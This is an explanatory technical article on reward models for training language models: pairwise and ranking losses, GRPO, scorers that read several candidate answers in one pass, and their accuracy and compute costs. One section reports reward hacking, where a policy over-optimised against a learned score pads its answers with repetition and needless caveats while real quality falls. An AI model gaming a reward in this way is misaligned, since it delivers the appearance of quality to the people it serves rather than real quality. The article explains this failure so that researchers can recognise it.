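# Reward models that score several candidate answers at once, and the risk of over-optimising them

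## What a reward model does and how its scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgements about which answers people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgements, either to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model to write better ones. The technique became standard in building chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Most reward models read one answer at a time. Newer designs read several answers to the same prompt together, which can save computation and lets the network compare them directly. In both designs, the score is an estimate with errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to exploit those errors.

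### From comparisons to a score

The process starts with a prompt, such as a user's question. The policy, which is the language model that developers want to improve, writes several answers. The answers differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. Each answer is called a candidate, and all the candidates for one prompt form a group. An annotator then picks the better of two candidates.

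*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer reply, and nobody had to write an ideal answer. That is much of the appeal of collecting preferences, because people find it easier to compare two texts than to compose a perfect one, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct text for a network to imitate.

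Ranking several answers yields many comparisons at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine candidates per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey) that these heavily overlapping pairs made the reward model overfit when they were scattered through the training data, so the InstructGPT team kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their loss. Developers can also have another language model compare the answers, which is far cheaper. However, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that AI annotators tend to favour their own outputs and can favour an answer because of its position in the input.

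Engineers usually build the scorer from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small layer that outputs a single number. The network processes the prompt and one candidate answer. Its internal state at the last token is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a model like LLaMA 7B, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of that list to produce the score. The score has no natural unit and is initially meaningless.

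Training gives it meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The model assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their hidden strengths. With the scores as strengths, the probability that the annotator prefers the chosen answer is

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

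where the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the reward model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one 2.0, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the model is larger.

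Only the difference enters the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer, and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big(r_{\text{chosen}} + c(x)\big) - \big(r_{\text{rejected}} + c(x)\big) = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairwise training therefore doesn't determine whether an answer scoring 3.1 on a question about tax law is better than one scoring 2.4 on a request for a poem.

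Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect comparisons between answers to that prompt, but it can affect comparisons across prompts, which developers sometimes make when they use reward scores to filter large datasets. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each, keeping the top-scoring 30 percent of all the answers. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately sampled answers to the same prompt, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected answers still fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had trained only on pairs, so their loss didn't require a useful constant for each prompt, but they had apparently learned one anyway.

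In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on numerical ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 percent of pairs correct, against 75.3), but people had rated the answers it selected 0.12 points lower. A developer who wants to filter across prompts should therefore test whether scores are comparable between prompts rather than assume it. The free constant doesn't affect comparisons within a group, because it is the same for every candidate.

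### Numerical scores and written verdicts

The network just described is a discriminative reward model, meaning a language model with an added output layer that returns a number. It is also a single-response scorer, because it reads one candidate at a time. A multi-response scorer instead reads all the candidates in one sequence and scores them in one pass.

A generative judge keeps its ordinary language output and writes its verdict as text. In *GRAM* (2025), the judge reads an instruction, the prompt and two answers, then predicts a label for the better one. Other generative judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, with instructions to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie.

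A capable model can do this without any preference training, and a developer can read its explanation. It can also use extra computation at scoring time, and *RRC* (2026), which trains policies on rankings from generative judges, reports better policies when the judge is given more computation. But writing out a verdict is slower than computing one number, and the verdicts can be coarse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate each answer ten times with a single digit and averaged the results, 27 and 36 percent of the pairs from the same prompt, respectively, were still tied. Lambert adds that generative judges have tended to trail discriminative reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

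### Picking an answer, or training the policy

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N. The policy samples N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so it must generate N answers for every question.

Reinforcement learning does that work during training instead, adjusting the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A raw score is not enough for this, because a score of 1.0 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The training method therefore compares each score with a baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the answer's advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for RLHF, trains an additional network, typically another copy of the language model, to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline.

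Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network and uses the group's own average. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work, and in 2026 DeepSeek used it again to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. For a group of G candidates with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of candidate i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

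where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. For the four scores above, the mean is 0.75. The squared distances from it add up to 3.25, a quarter of that is 0.81, and the square root is 0.90. Dividing each distance by 0.90 gives the advantages in the table, which also shows the same calculation after adding 10 to every score.

| Score | Distance from mean of 0.75 | Advantage | Score plus 10 | Distance from mean of 10.75 | Advantage |
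|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 12.0 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 11.0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.28 | 10.5 | -0.25 | -0.28 |
| -0.5 | -1.25 | -1.39 | 9.5 | -1.25 | -1.39 |

Adding 10 to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which also rises by 10. The subtraction therefore removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined.

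(Readers who check such figures against software may find slightly different ones. Some programs divide the squared distances by one less than the number of candidates, which here gives 1.20 and 0.24. The GRPO lesson from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, follows that convention: eight answers, four correct and four wrong, have a standard deviation of 0.53 there and not 0.50.)

The update then raises the probability of every token in a candidate if the candidate's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a limit on how much one step can change the probabilities. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, even the tokens of a bad sentence in a good answer.

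Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely the scores are spread. Scores of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and -0.05 are ten times closer together than those in the table, yet they produce the same four advantages. Four answers with nearly equal scores can therefore change the policy as much as four with very different scores, and when the scores come from a learned model, gaps that small may be mostly noise. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for a related reason: dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. But a question with one correct answer among many failures may be especially useful to learn from, and dropping the division removes its extra weight.

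### When the score and the quality part ways

Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, which is the quality they want. Nobody can write the gold reward down as a formula, so experimenters represent it with human judgement or a much larger reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of stronger judges for this, and counts the cases where the scorer used in training accepts an answer on some criterion but the panel rejects it.

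Suppose the annotators usually preferred the longer of two answers because it usually covered more. The reward model learns, among other things, that length is good. Early in training, the policy adds steps it used to leave out, and both the proxy reward and the gold reward rise. Once it has nothing useful left to add, it starts repeating itself and adding unnecessary caveats. The proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls and then falls. This stage is called over-optimisation. The padding is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without the quality that reward is meant to reflect. Researchers can measure and, to a degree, predict how soon the gold reward starts to fall.

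The problem can arise even if the reward model was good at first. The reward model learned from a finite set of answers, and training the policy moves its output away from them. Pan and colleagues describe this as a problem of extrapolation, because the further the policy moves, the more often the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

To say how far the policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They compare the current policy π with the reference policy π_ref, the policy as it stood before optimisation began. For each answer that the current policy writes, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is now than it was under the reference policy, and then they average:

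$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, which the reference policy gives equally often. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

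RLHF commonly uses the KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves from a reference policy. In the objective that Liu and colleagues set out, the policy maximises its expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, so a larger τ keeps it closer to the reference policy. However, the divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so it can't be used to tell whether the policy moved towards better answers or towards padding.

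### Checkable answers and learned rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answers, so developers don't need a learned score. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert points out in his lectures that it uses the same training algorithms as RLHF and differs only in the source of the reward.

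Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, owe a lot to this approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model with just two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The team chose not to use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen such models fall to reward hacking in large training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a checking program also takes very little compute and returns the same score every time. A developer can also work out in advance what the program encourages. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and that being able to verify correctness does not determine how much each should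 count.

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a short story or careful advice, have no such checker, and paying people to judge every training sample costs too much. Developers therefore still use learned rewards for these requests, increasingly with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one before a formula combines the results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics and generative judges now matter in large-scale training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that combined the two kinds of reward, using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions, and got better results than with either alone.

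A rubric is still a proxy, and a policy can learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of it. But learned rewards can produce gains that people notice. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for creative writing with rubric-based rewards and no new human labels. Human readers preferred the trained policy's writing to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. Their preference matters because a higher score from the judge used in training would have proved very little.

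## Building a reward model that scores all candidates in one forward pass

A single-response scorer learns from comparisons, but its input contains only one answer at a time. Suppose two answers to a question about a photograph disagree on how many people it shows. A person would notice the disagreement and count again, but a single-response scorer can't use it. In a multi-response scorer, one candidate's score can depend on another candidate's text.

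Researchers used losses that compare whole groups of candidate answers well before they built reward models that take a whole group as input, and most of the mathematics comes from that older work.

### Losses for a whole ranking

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes a step towards scoring all candidates in one pass. The reward model processed each of a prompt's ranked answers once, and the loss then used every pair of scores. A ranking of nine answers took nine forward passes (runs of the network over an input) instead of one for each of the 36 pairs. Each pass still covered a single answer, so only the loss compared the answers.

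Splitting a ranking into pairs treats overlapping facts as if they were separate. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing new. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by giving a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer from the full group, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores still in play. With K answers numbered in ranked order,

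$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

and the Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of this product. Take four candidates with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -0.5, and suppose the annotator ranked them in that order. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61.

| Choice | Calculation | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
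| Best of four | 7.39 / 12.36 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Best of the remaining three | 2.72 / 4.97 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Best of the remaining two | 1.65 / 2.26 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Last one left | 0.61 / 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The whole ranking has a probability of 0.24, and the loss is 1.43 (adding the rounded figures gives 1.42). With two answers, only one factor in the product differs from 1, so the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

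*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares a loss on the full ranking with InstructGPT's loss, which splits the ranking into pairs. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer and annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods find the right weights given enough data, but the full-ranking loss gives estimates with a smaller variance when samples are large. In a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full-ranking loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers per ranking than with four.

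The advantage depends on people ranking the way the model assumes, which they may not. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under Plackett-Luce, comparisons between separate pairs in one ranking are statistically independent. A list with four copies of answer A and four of answer B would then yield four independent judgements of which is better, but a real annotator would give the same opinion four times. The length of a useful list is also limited, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier advice that people should rank no more than seven options at a time.

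Lambert mentions the early open models Starling 7B and 34B, whose developers trained reward models with a Plackett-Luce loss and then used them in RLHF much like any other reward model.

### From one sequence to several scores

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the network compare the candidates itself. The scorer joins the prompt, including any image or video, and all the candidates into one sequence, with a separator token between candidates. The separator is a special token with its own ID, so the software can always find where one candidate ends and the next begins.

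The network processes this sequence once and produces a hidden state, here a list of 2,560 numbers, at every token. The scorer keeps only the state at each candidate's last token, so four candidates give four states. In this kind of network, a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token in an answer can have a state that reflects the whole answer.

A small two-layer network, the same for every candidate, then turns each state $h_i$ into a score:

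$$r_i = w_2^{\top}\,\phi(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \phi(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The first layer reduces the 2,560 numbers to 1,024. The function φ, called SiLU, then multiplies each of the 1,024 by its own sigmoid, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the results. This scoring head has about 2.6 million weights, less than 0.1% of the 4 billion in the language model beneath it.

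For training, the scorer needs to know only which candidate the annotator ranked first. The loss is the cross-entropy over the group:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

The probability that the annotator prefers a given candidate to all the others is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product. For scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -0.5, with the first candidate the best, the probability is 7.39 / 12.36, or about 0.60, and the loss is about 0.51. If the annotator had preferred the second candidate, the probability would be about 0.22 and the loss about 1.51.

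The slope of the loss shows how training changes the scores. It pushes the best candidate's score up with a force of one minus that candidate's probability, here 0.40, and pushes each other score down with a force equal to that candidate's own probability, here 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. Training therefore lowers the closest rival's score the most and hardly changes the score of a candidate already far below the rest.

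With two candidates, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the best score gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = -\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Datasets of pairs and datasets of longer rankings can therefore go into the same training run without any special handling.

The cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the losing candidates. If the annotator had ranked the last three candidates in the reverse order of their scores, the Plackett-Luce loss would rise from 1.43 to 3.59, but the cross-entropy would stay at 0.51. This hardly matters for best-of-N, which uses only the top candidate. But GRPO computes an advantage for every candidate in the group, so mistakes in scoring the lower-ranked candidates also affect the policy it trains.

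Like Bradley-Terry, the cross-entropy loss leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. In a multi-response scorer, that constant can also vary with the set of candidates, because the network computes each score from a sequence that contains other candidates. The same answer can score 1.5 in one group and 0.2 in another without either score being wrong. This doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but it can mislead a developer who keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold.

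### What the causal mask allows

The rule that a token's state can draw only on earlier tokens is known as the causal mask. Language models need it because they learn to predict the next token and must not have access to it in advance. In a multi-response scorer, it makes the comparison one-sided:

| Candidate | Text its score can depend on |
|---|---|
| First | The prompt and the first candidate |
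| Second | The prompt and the first two candidates |
| Third | The prompt and the first three candidates |
| Fourth | The prompt and all four candidates |

The network scores the first candidate much as a single-response scorer would, without information about the others. Only the last candidate's score can depend on all the candidates.

This is less of a handicap than it may seem, because only differences between scores matter, and in any pair of candidates the network can use both texts to score the later one. If the second answer corrects a mistake in the first, the network can raise the second score, which changes the difference just as lowering the first would.

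The mask harms the ranking when a later candidate contains information about two earlier ones. Suppose the first two answers give different dates for a treaty, and the third quotes the treaty's opening line, which settles the date. The network can give the third answer a high score, but it can't use the quotation to change the scores of the first two, so their order stays the same.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the candidates within each training sample so that the network would not learn that good answers tend to appear in a particular position. Shuffling removes that pattern from the data, but the network still uses more information to score later candidates than earlier ones.

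### Training data and design choices

The main model is built on Molmo2-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that takes images, video and text as input. The team left its image-processing part unchanged and adapted the language part with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of much thinner matrices whose product is added to each one. The two thin matrices shared an inner dimension, called the rank, of 64. Training ran for three passes over the data, with batches of 64 samples and sequences of up to 24,576 tokens.

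Yang and colleagues collected about 881,000 samples from ten existing preference datasets and used 436,000 of them. They limited the share of the largest datasets and repeated examples from categories with few samples, such as safety and document understanding. In 35.1 percent of the samples, annotators had ranked more than two answers. Nectar, a text-only dataset, has seven answers per prompt, and one of the multimodal datasets has up to thirteen.

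To choose a design, the team trained variants on a 73,000-sample subset and compared their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The chosen design averaged 64.8 percent.

| Part of the design | Chosen version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | Two layers with SiLU: 64.8 | One linear layer: 64.0; two layers with other functions: 60.5 to 64.0 |
| Candidate's representation | Last token: 64.8 | Average over all tokens: 64.6; combinations of first and last token: 62.7 to 63.4 |
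| Loss | Cross-entropy: 64.8 | Plackett-Luce: 63.8 |

Most of these differences are small. A linear layer like the one in an ordinary reward model scores within a point of the two-layer head, and averaging over all of a candidate's tokens works almost as well as using only the last one.

The comparison of losses is the most surprising, because cross-entropy has the higher average even though the Plackett-Luce loss uses more of the annotators' work and is supported by the theory of Zhu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to identify the best answer is more effective than modelling the complete order, but their results on individual benchmarks give that explanation little support. The two losses are identical for pairs, so they should differ most on longer groups. Yet they are practically tied on the two benchmarks with four answers per prompt, at 52.5 against 51.7 percent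 on images and 47.1 against 47.3 percent on video. Cross-entropy's lead in the average comes mostly from VL-RewardBench, where it is 6.2 points ahead, while Plackett-Luce is 3.2 points ahead on VideoRewardBench. Both of these benchmarks use pairs. A developer with good full rankings therefore has reason to try both losses.

Some of the benchmarks are also small. The image benchmark with four answers has 240 prompts, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about three points. Accuracy on that benchmark ranged from 42.5 to 52.5 percent when the team changed only the function inside the scoring head. The team picked its design on the same six benchmarks it used for the final results, so those results are probably slightly too high.

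### Accuracy on six benchmarks

The Molmo2 scorer trained on all 436,000 samples averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across six benchmarks. In four of them, it had to pick the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50 percent. In the other two, MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video, which the team built itself, it had to pick the best of four, where guessing gives 25 percent.

The scorer's average is higher than that of any other model in the comparison, including much larger models used as generative judges. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, averaged 69.5 percent, and the open Qwen3-VL-32B, with eight times as many parameters as the scorer, averaged 66.9 percent. The best of the other purpose-built reward models, a generative judge called R1-Reward, averaged 66.5 percent. Molmo2-4B itself, used as a judge without this training, averaged 59.7 percent.

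However, the lead comes mostly from VL-RewardBench (82.2 percent, against 75.0 for GPT-5) and MM-RLHF RewardBench (92.4 against 71.8). The training data included 16,000 samples from the MM-RLHF project, which also produced the second benchmark, so that test may have been unusually similar to the training data. On Multimodal RewardBench, the scorer gets 73.2 percent, well behind R1-Reward's 82.2.

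The scorer is designed to pick the best of four answers, and its results on that task are mixed. On images, it found the best answer 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for GPT-5. The gap was widest on visual reasoning, where the scorer's 55.0 percent was below the untrained Molmo2-4B's 58.8 percent. On video, the scorer and GPT-5 were about level, at 50.7 and 50.1 percent.

The video benchmark also shows the effect of a loss that depends only on which answer is best. Qwen3-VL-32B picked the best video answer 49.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than the scorer, but its full rankings were closer to the human ones. Its Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.592, compared with 0.550 for the scorer.

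Yang and colleagues tested the scorer's accuracy only on up to four candidates, though they measured its speed on up to 16. GRPO groups are often larger than four, so the accuracy may not carry over to them.

### Does reading the candidates together help?

High accuracy could come from good data or a good base model. To test whether scoring the candidates together helps, Yang and colleagues trained a multi-response scorer with cross-entropy and a single-response scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 73,000 samples. They ran the comparison on both Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

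| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | Molmo2, multi-response | Molmo2, single-response | Qwen3-VL, multi-response | Qwen3-VL, single-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 2 | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 2 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 2 | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 2 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
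| MR²Bench-Video | 4 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2 as the base model, the multi-response scorer beats the single-response scorer on every benchmark, by almost 11 points on average. With Qwen3-VL, its average lead is only 2.1 points, and the single-response scorer does better on all three image benchmarks that compare pairs of answers. The multi-response scorer's lead is more consistent when there are four answers to choose from, at 7 to 11 points on both base models.

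The large gap on Molmo2 may overstate the advantage of joint reading, because the baseline is weak. The single-response scorer reached 54.0 percent, below the 59.7 percent that the same base model achieved as a judge with no preference training, so something seems to have gone wrong in that training run. On Qwen3-VL, where the single-response scorer performed about as well as the base model did as a judge (63.0 against 63.5 percent), the advantage of joint reading is much smaller.

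The multi-response scorer had the other candidates in its input, but for groups of more than two it also had a different loss from the single-response scorer. A single-response scorer could use the same cross-entropy loss by scoring each candidate separately and then comparing all the scores in the loss. Without that control, it's hard to tell how much of the gain on groups of four comes from the shared input and how much from the loss. The comparison also used only a sixth of the data, so the gap might shrink or grow with the rest.

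### Joint scorers for text alone

Nearly half of the training samples for *You Only Judge Once* contained only text, but all six benchmarks involve images or video. Evidence on text-only tasks has to come from related designs, one of which has a cleaner control.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer for mathematics problems. A language model writes up to 64 solutions to the same problem, each with a final answer. The scorer takes the model's hidden states at the tokens of those final answers, joins them into one sequence and passes them through a single transformer layer. The layer has no causal mask between finished solutions, so each score can depend on every other solution. Part of the layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, is restricted to solutions with mathematically equivalent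 answers. The scorer also receives the share of solutions that agree with each answer.

Its loss uses a separate label for each solution, correct or incorrect, and the scorer learns to predict the probability that each one is correct. It can therefore give every solution a low score if all of them are wrong, whereas cross-entropy over the group always treats one solution as the best, however bad they all are. Preference data for open-ended requests usually lack such labels, so Yang and colleagues couldn't simply use the same loss.

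As a control, Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one solution at a time. It did no better than a simple two-layer network on a single hidden state, and sometimes did worse. When the network was given all 64 solutions, its Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) on problems from the AIME competition was about half the simple network's. On AMC12, another competition, picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions gave the right answer 58.7 percent of the time, against 55.2 percent for the best baseline, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The gains must come from the other solutions, since almost nothing else differed between the two versions of the network.

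The gains don't seem to come just from favouring answers that many solutions share. Such answers are more likely to be right, but voting by itself did worst of all the methods on every dataset. The team also retrained the scorer with a coin flip in place of the program that checks whether two answers are equivalent. The scorer's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell only from 34.8 to 33.6 percent, while that of a method combining the simple network with weighted votes fell from 32.1 to 24.6 percent. The scorer evidently gets useful information from the hidden states, although that may include some agreement between answers that it detects without the checker.

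Kim and colleagues' scorer showed clear and consistent gains only with 16 or more solutions, whereas Yang and colleagues found gains of 7 to 11 points with just four. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that Kim and colleagues' scorer works from the hidden states of the short final answers, where the useful signal may be a statistical pattern that takes many samples to show. A scorer with the full text of the candidates could benefit from a single candidate that reveals a mistake in another.

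Other text systems combine the same parts differently. *Language Ranker* (2025) takes one hidden state for the prompt and one for each candidate from a chosen layer of the model that wrote them. It then ranks the candidates with either a transformer block that processes them together or a small network that processes each one separately. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) is closer to Yang and colleagues' design because it places the full text of several reasoning attempts in one sequence. It uses the language model's own probabilities for a plus or minus label after each step, rather than a scoring head, to find where an attempt first goes wrong. Each attempt's score depends on the earlier attempts and their proposed labels, so the comparison is one-sided here too.

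*FlashEvaluator* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that one-sidedness. It condenses each candidate into a single vector, then lets all the vectors exchange information in both directions before it computes the scores. Feng, Pu and colleagues developed it for recommendations at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where it is in use, and also tested it on language tasks. It can be trained with the same cross-entropy loss on the best candidate.

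They also offer a theoretical argument for scoring candidates together. It concerns the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a scorer's loss is on new data than on its training data. For n training groups of K candidates, and leaving out smaller terms, their upper limits on the gap are

$$\text{together: } \frac{4 L \Lambda C_{\text{hid}}}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{separately: } \frac{2 L \sqrt{K}\, C_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

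Here L measures how sharply the loss changes with the scores, the two C terms measure how flexible each network is, and Λ caps how much the final layer can amplify a change in its input. Only the limit for separate scoring grows with K, but this assumes that Λ stays the same for any number of candidates. The constants also matter for small groups. If ΛC_hid equals C_base, the two limits are equal at four candidates, and the limit for separate scoring is twice as large at 16.

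## Working out how much computation the single pass saves

Yang and colleagues' second reason for putting all the candidates in one sequence is that it takes up to N times less time and computation than scoring N candidates separately. The saving comes from processing the prompt once, whereas a single-response scorer normally processes it again for every candidate. The saving is therefore larger when the prompt is long compared with the answers. When the answers are long, a joint pass can take more computation than separate ones.

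### Counting tokens

For a prompt of P tokens and N candidates of A tokens each, separate scoring processes N(P + A) tokens, while a joint pass processes P + NA. Dividing one by the other gives the saving:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{N(P+A)}{P+NA} = \frac{N(1+\rho)}{N+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P}{A}$$

*From Generation to Scoring* (2026), which describes a labelling system at LinkedIn, derives the same formula. The saving approaches N only when the prompt is much longer than the answers. As the number of candidates grows, the saving approaches 1 + ρ, so if the prompt and each answer are equally long, it stays below a factor of two even with a thousand candidates.

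If a reward model scores four answers of 200 tokens each to a video prompt of 12,000 tokens, scoring them separately means processing 48,800 tokens. A joint pass processes 12,800, which is 3.8 times fewer. If the prompt is a 300-token question and the four answers are reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each, scoring them separately means processing 33,200 tokens. A joint pass processes 32,300, a saving of 3 percent.

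Both cases are realistic. *PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports typical prompt and answer lengths for several kinds of reinforcement learning. The table gives the paper's figures for the prompt's share of the text (the prompt plus one answer), along with the savings calculated from the formula.

| Task | Prompt's share | Saving, 4 candidates | Saving, 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
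| Questions about long documents | 90–99% | 3.1–3.9 times | 6.4–13.9 times |
| Questions about video | 86–98% | 2.8–3.8 times | 5.1–12.3 times |
| Questions about charts and diagrams | 76–83% | 2.3–2.7 times | 3.5–4.6 times |
| Software engineering by agents | 13% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Mathematics and code | 2–8% | 1.0–1.1 times | 1.0–1.1 times |

### Adding the cost of attention

Token counts don't capture all of the computation. Most of a network's computation is multiplying each token's state by weight matrices, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, regardless of sequence length. But attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the sequence length.

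This hardly changes the result in the video case, because the separate passes need 3.6 times as much attention computation as the joint pass. It matters a lot for the reasoning traces, where one sequence of 32,300 tokens needs about 3.8 times as much attention computation as four sequences of 8,300, because each trace attends to all the traces before it.

The effect on total computation depends on how much of it is attention. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the rule of thumb that attention becomes the larger part once the sequence is longer than eight times the network's hidden width. For a width of 2,560, as in Yang and colleagues' scorer, that is about 20,000 tokens.

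A more exact estimate needs the dimensions of a particular model. Qwen3-4B, an open text model, has the same width, and *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the rest: 4.02 billion parameters and 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads of 128 numbers, or 4,096 in all. The approximate number of operations for a sequence of T tokens is then

$$C(T) \approx 2 \times (4.02 \times 10^9) \times T \;+\; 2 \times 36 \times 4{,}096 \times T^2$$

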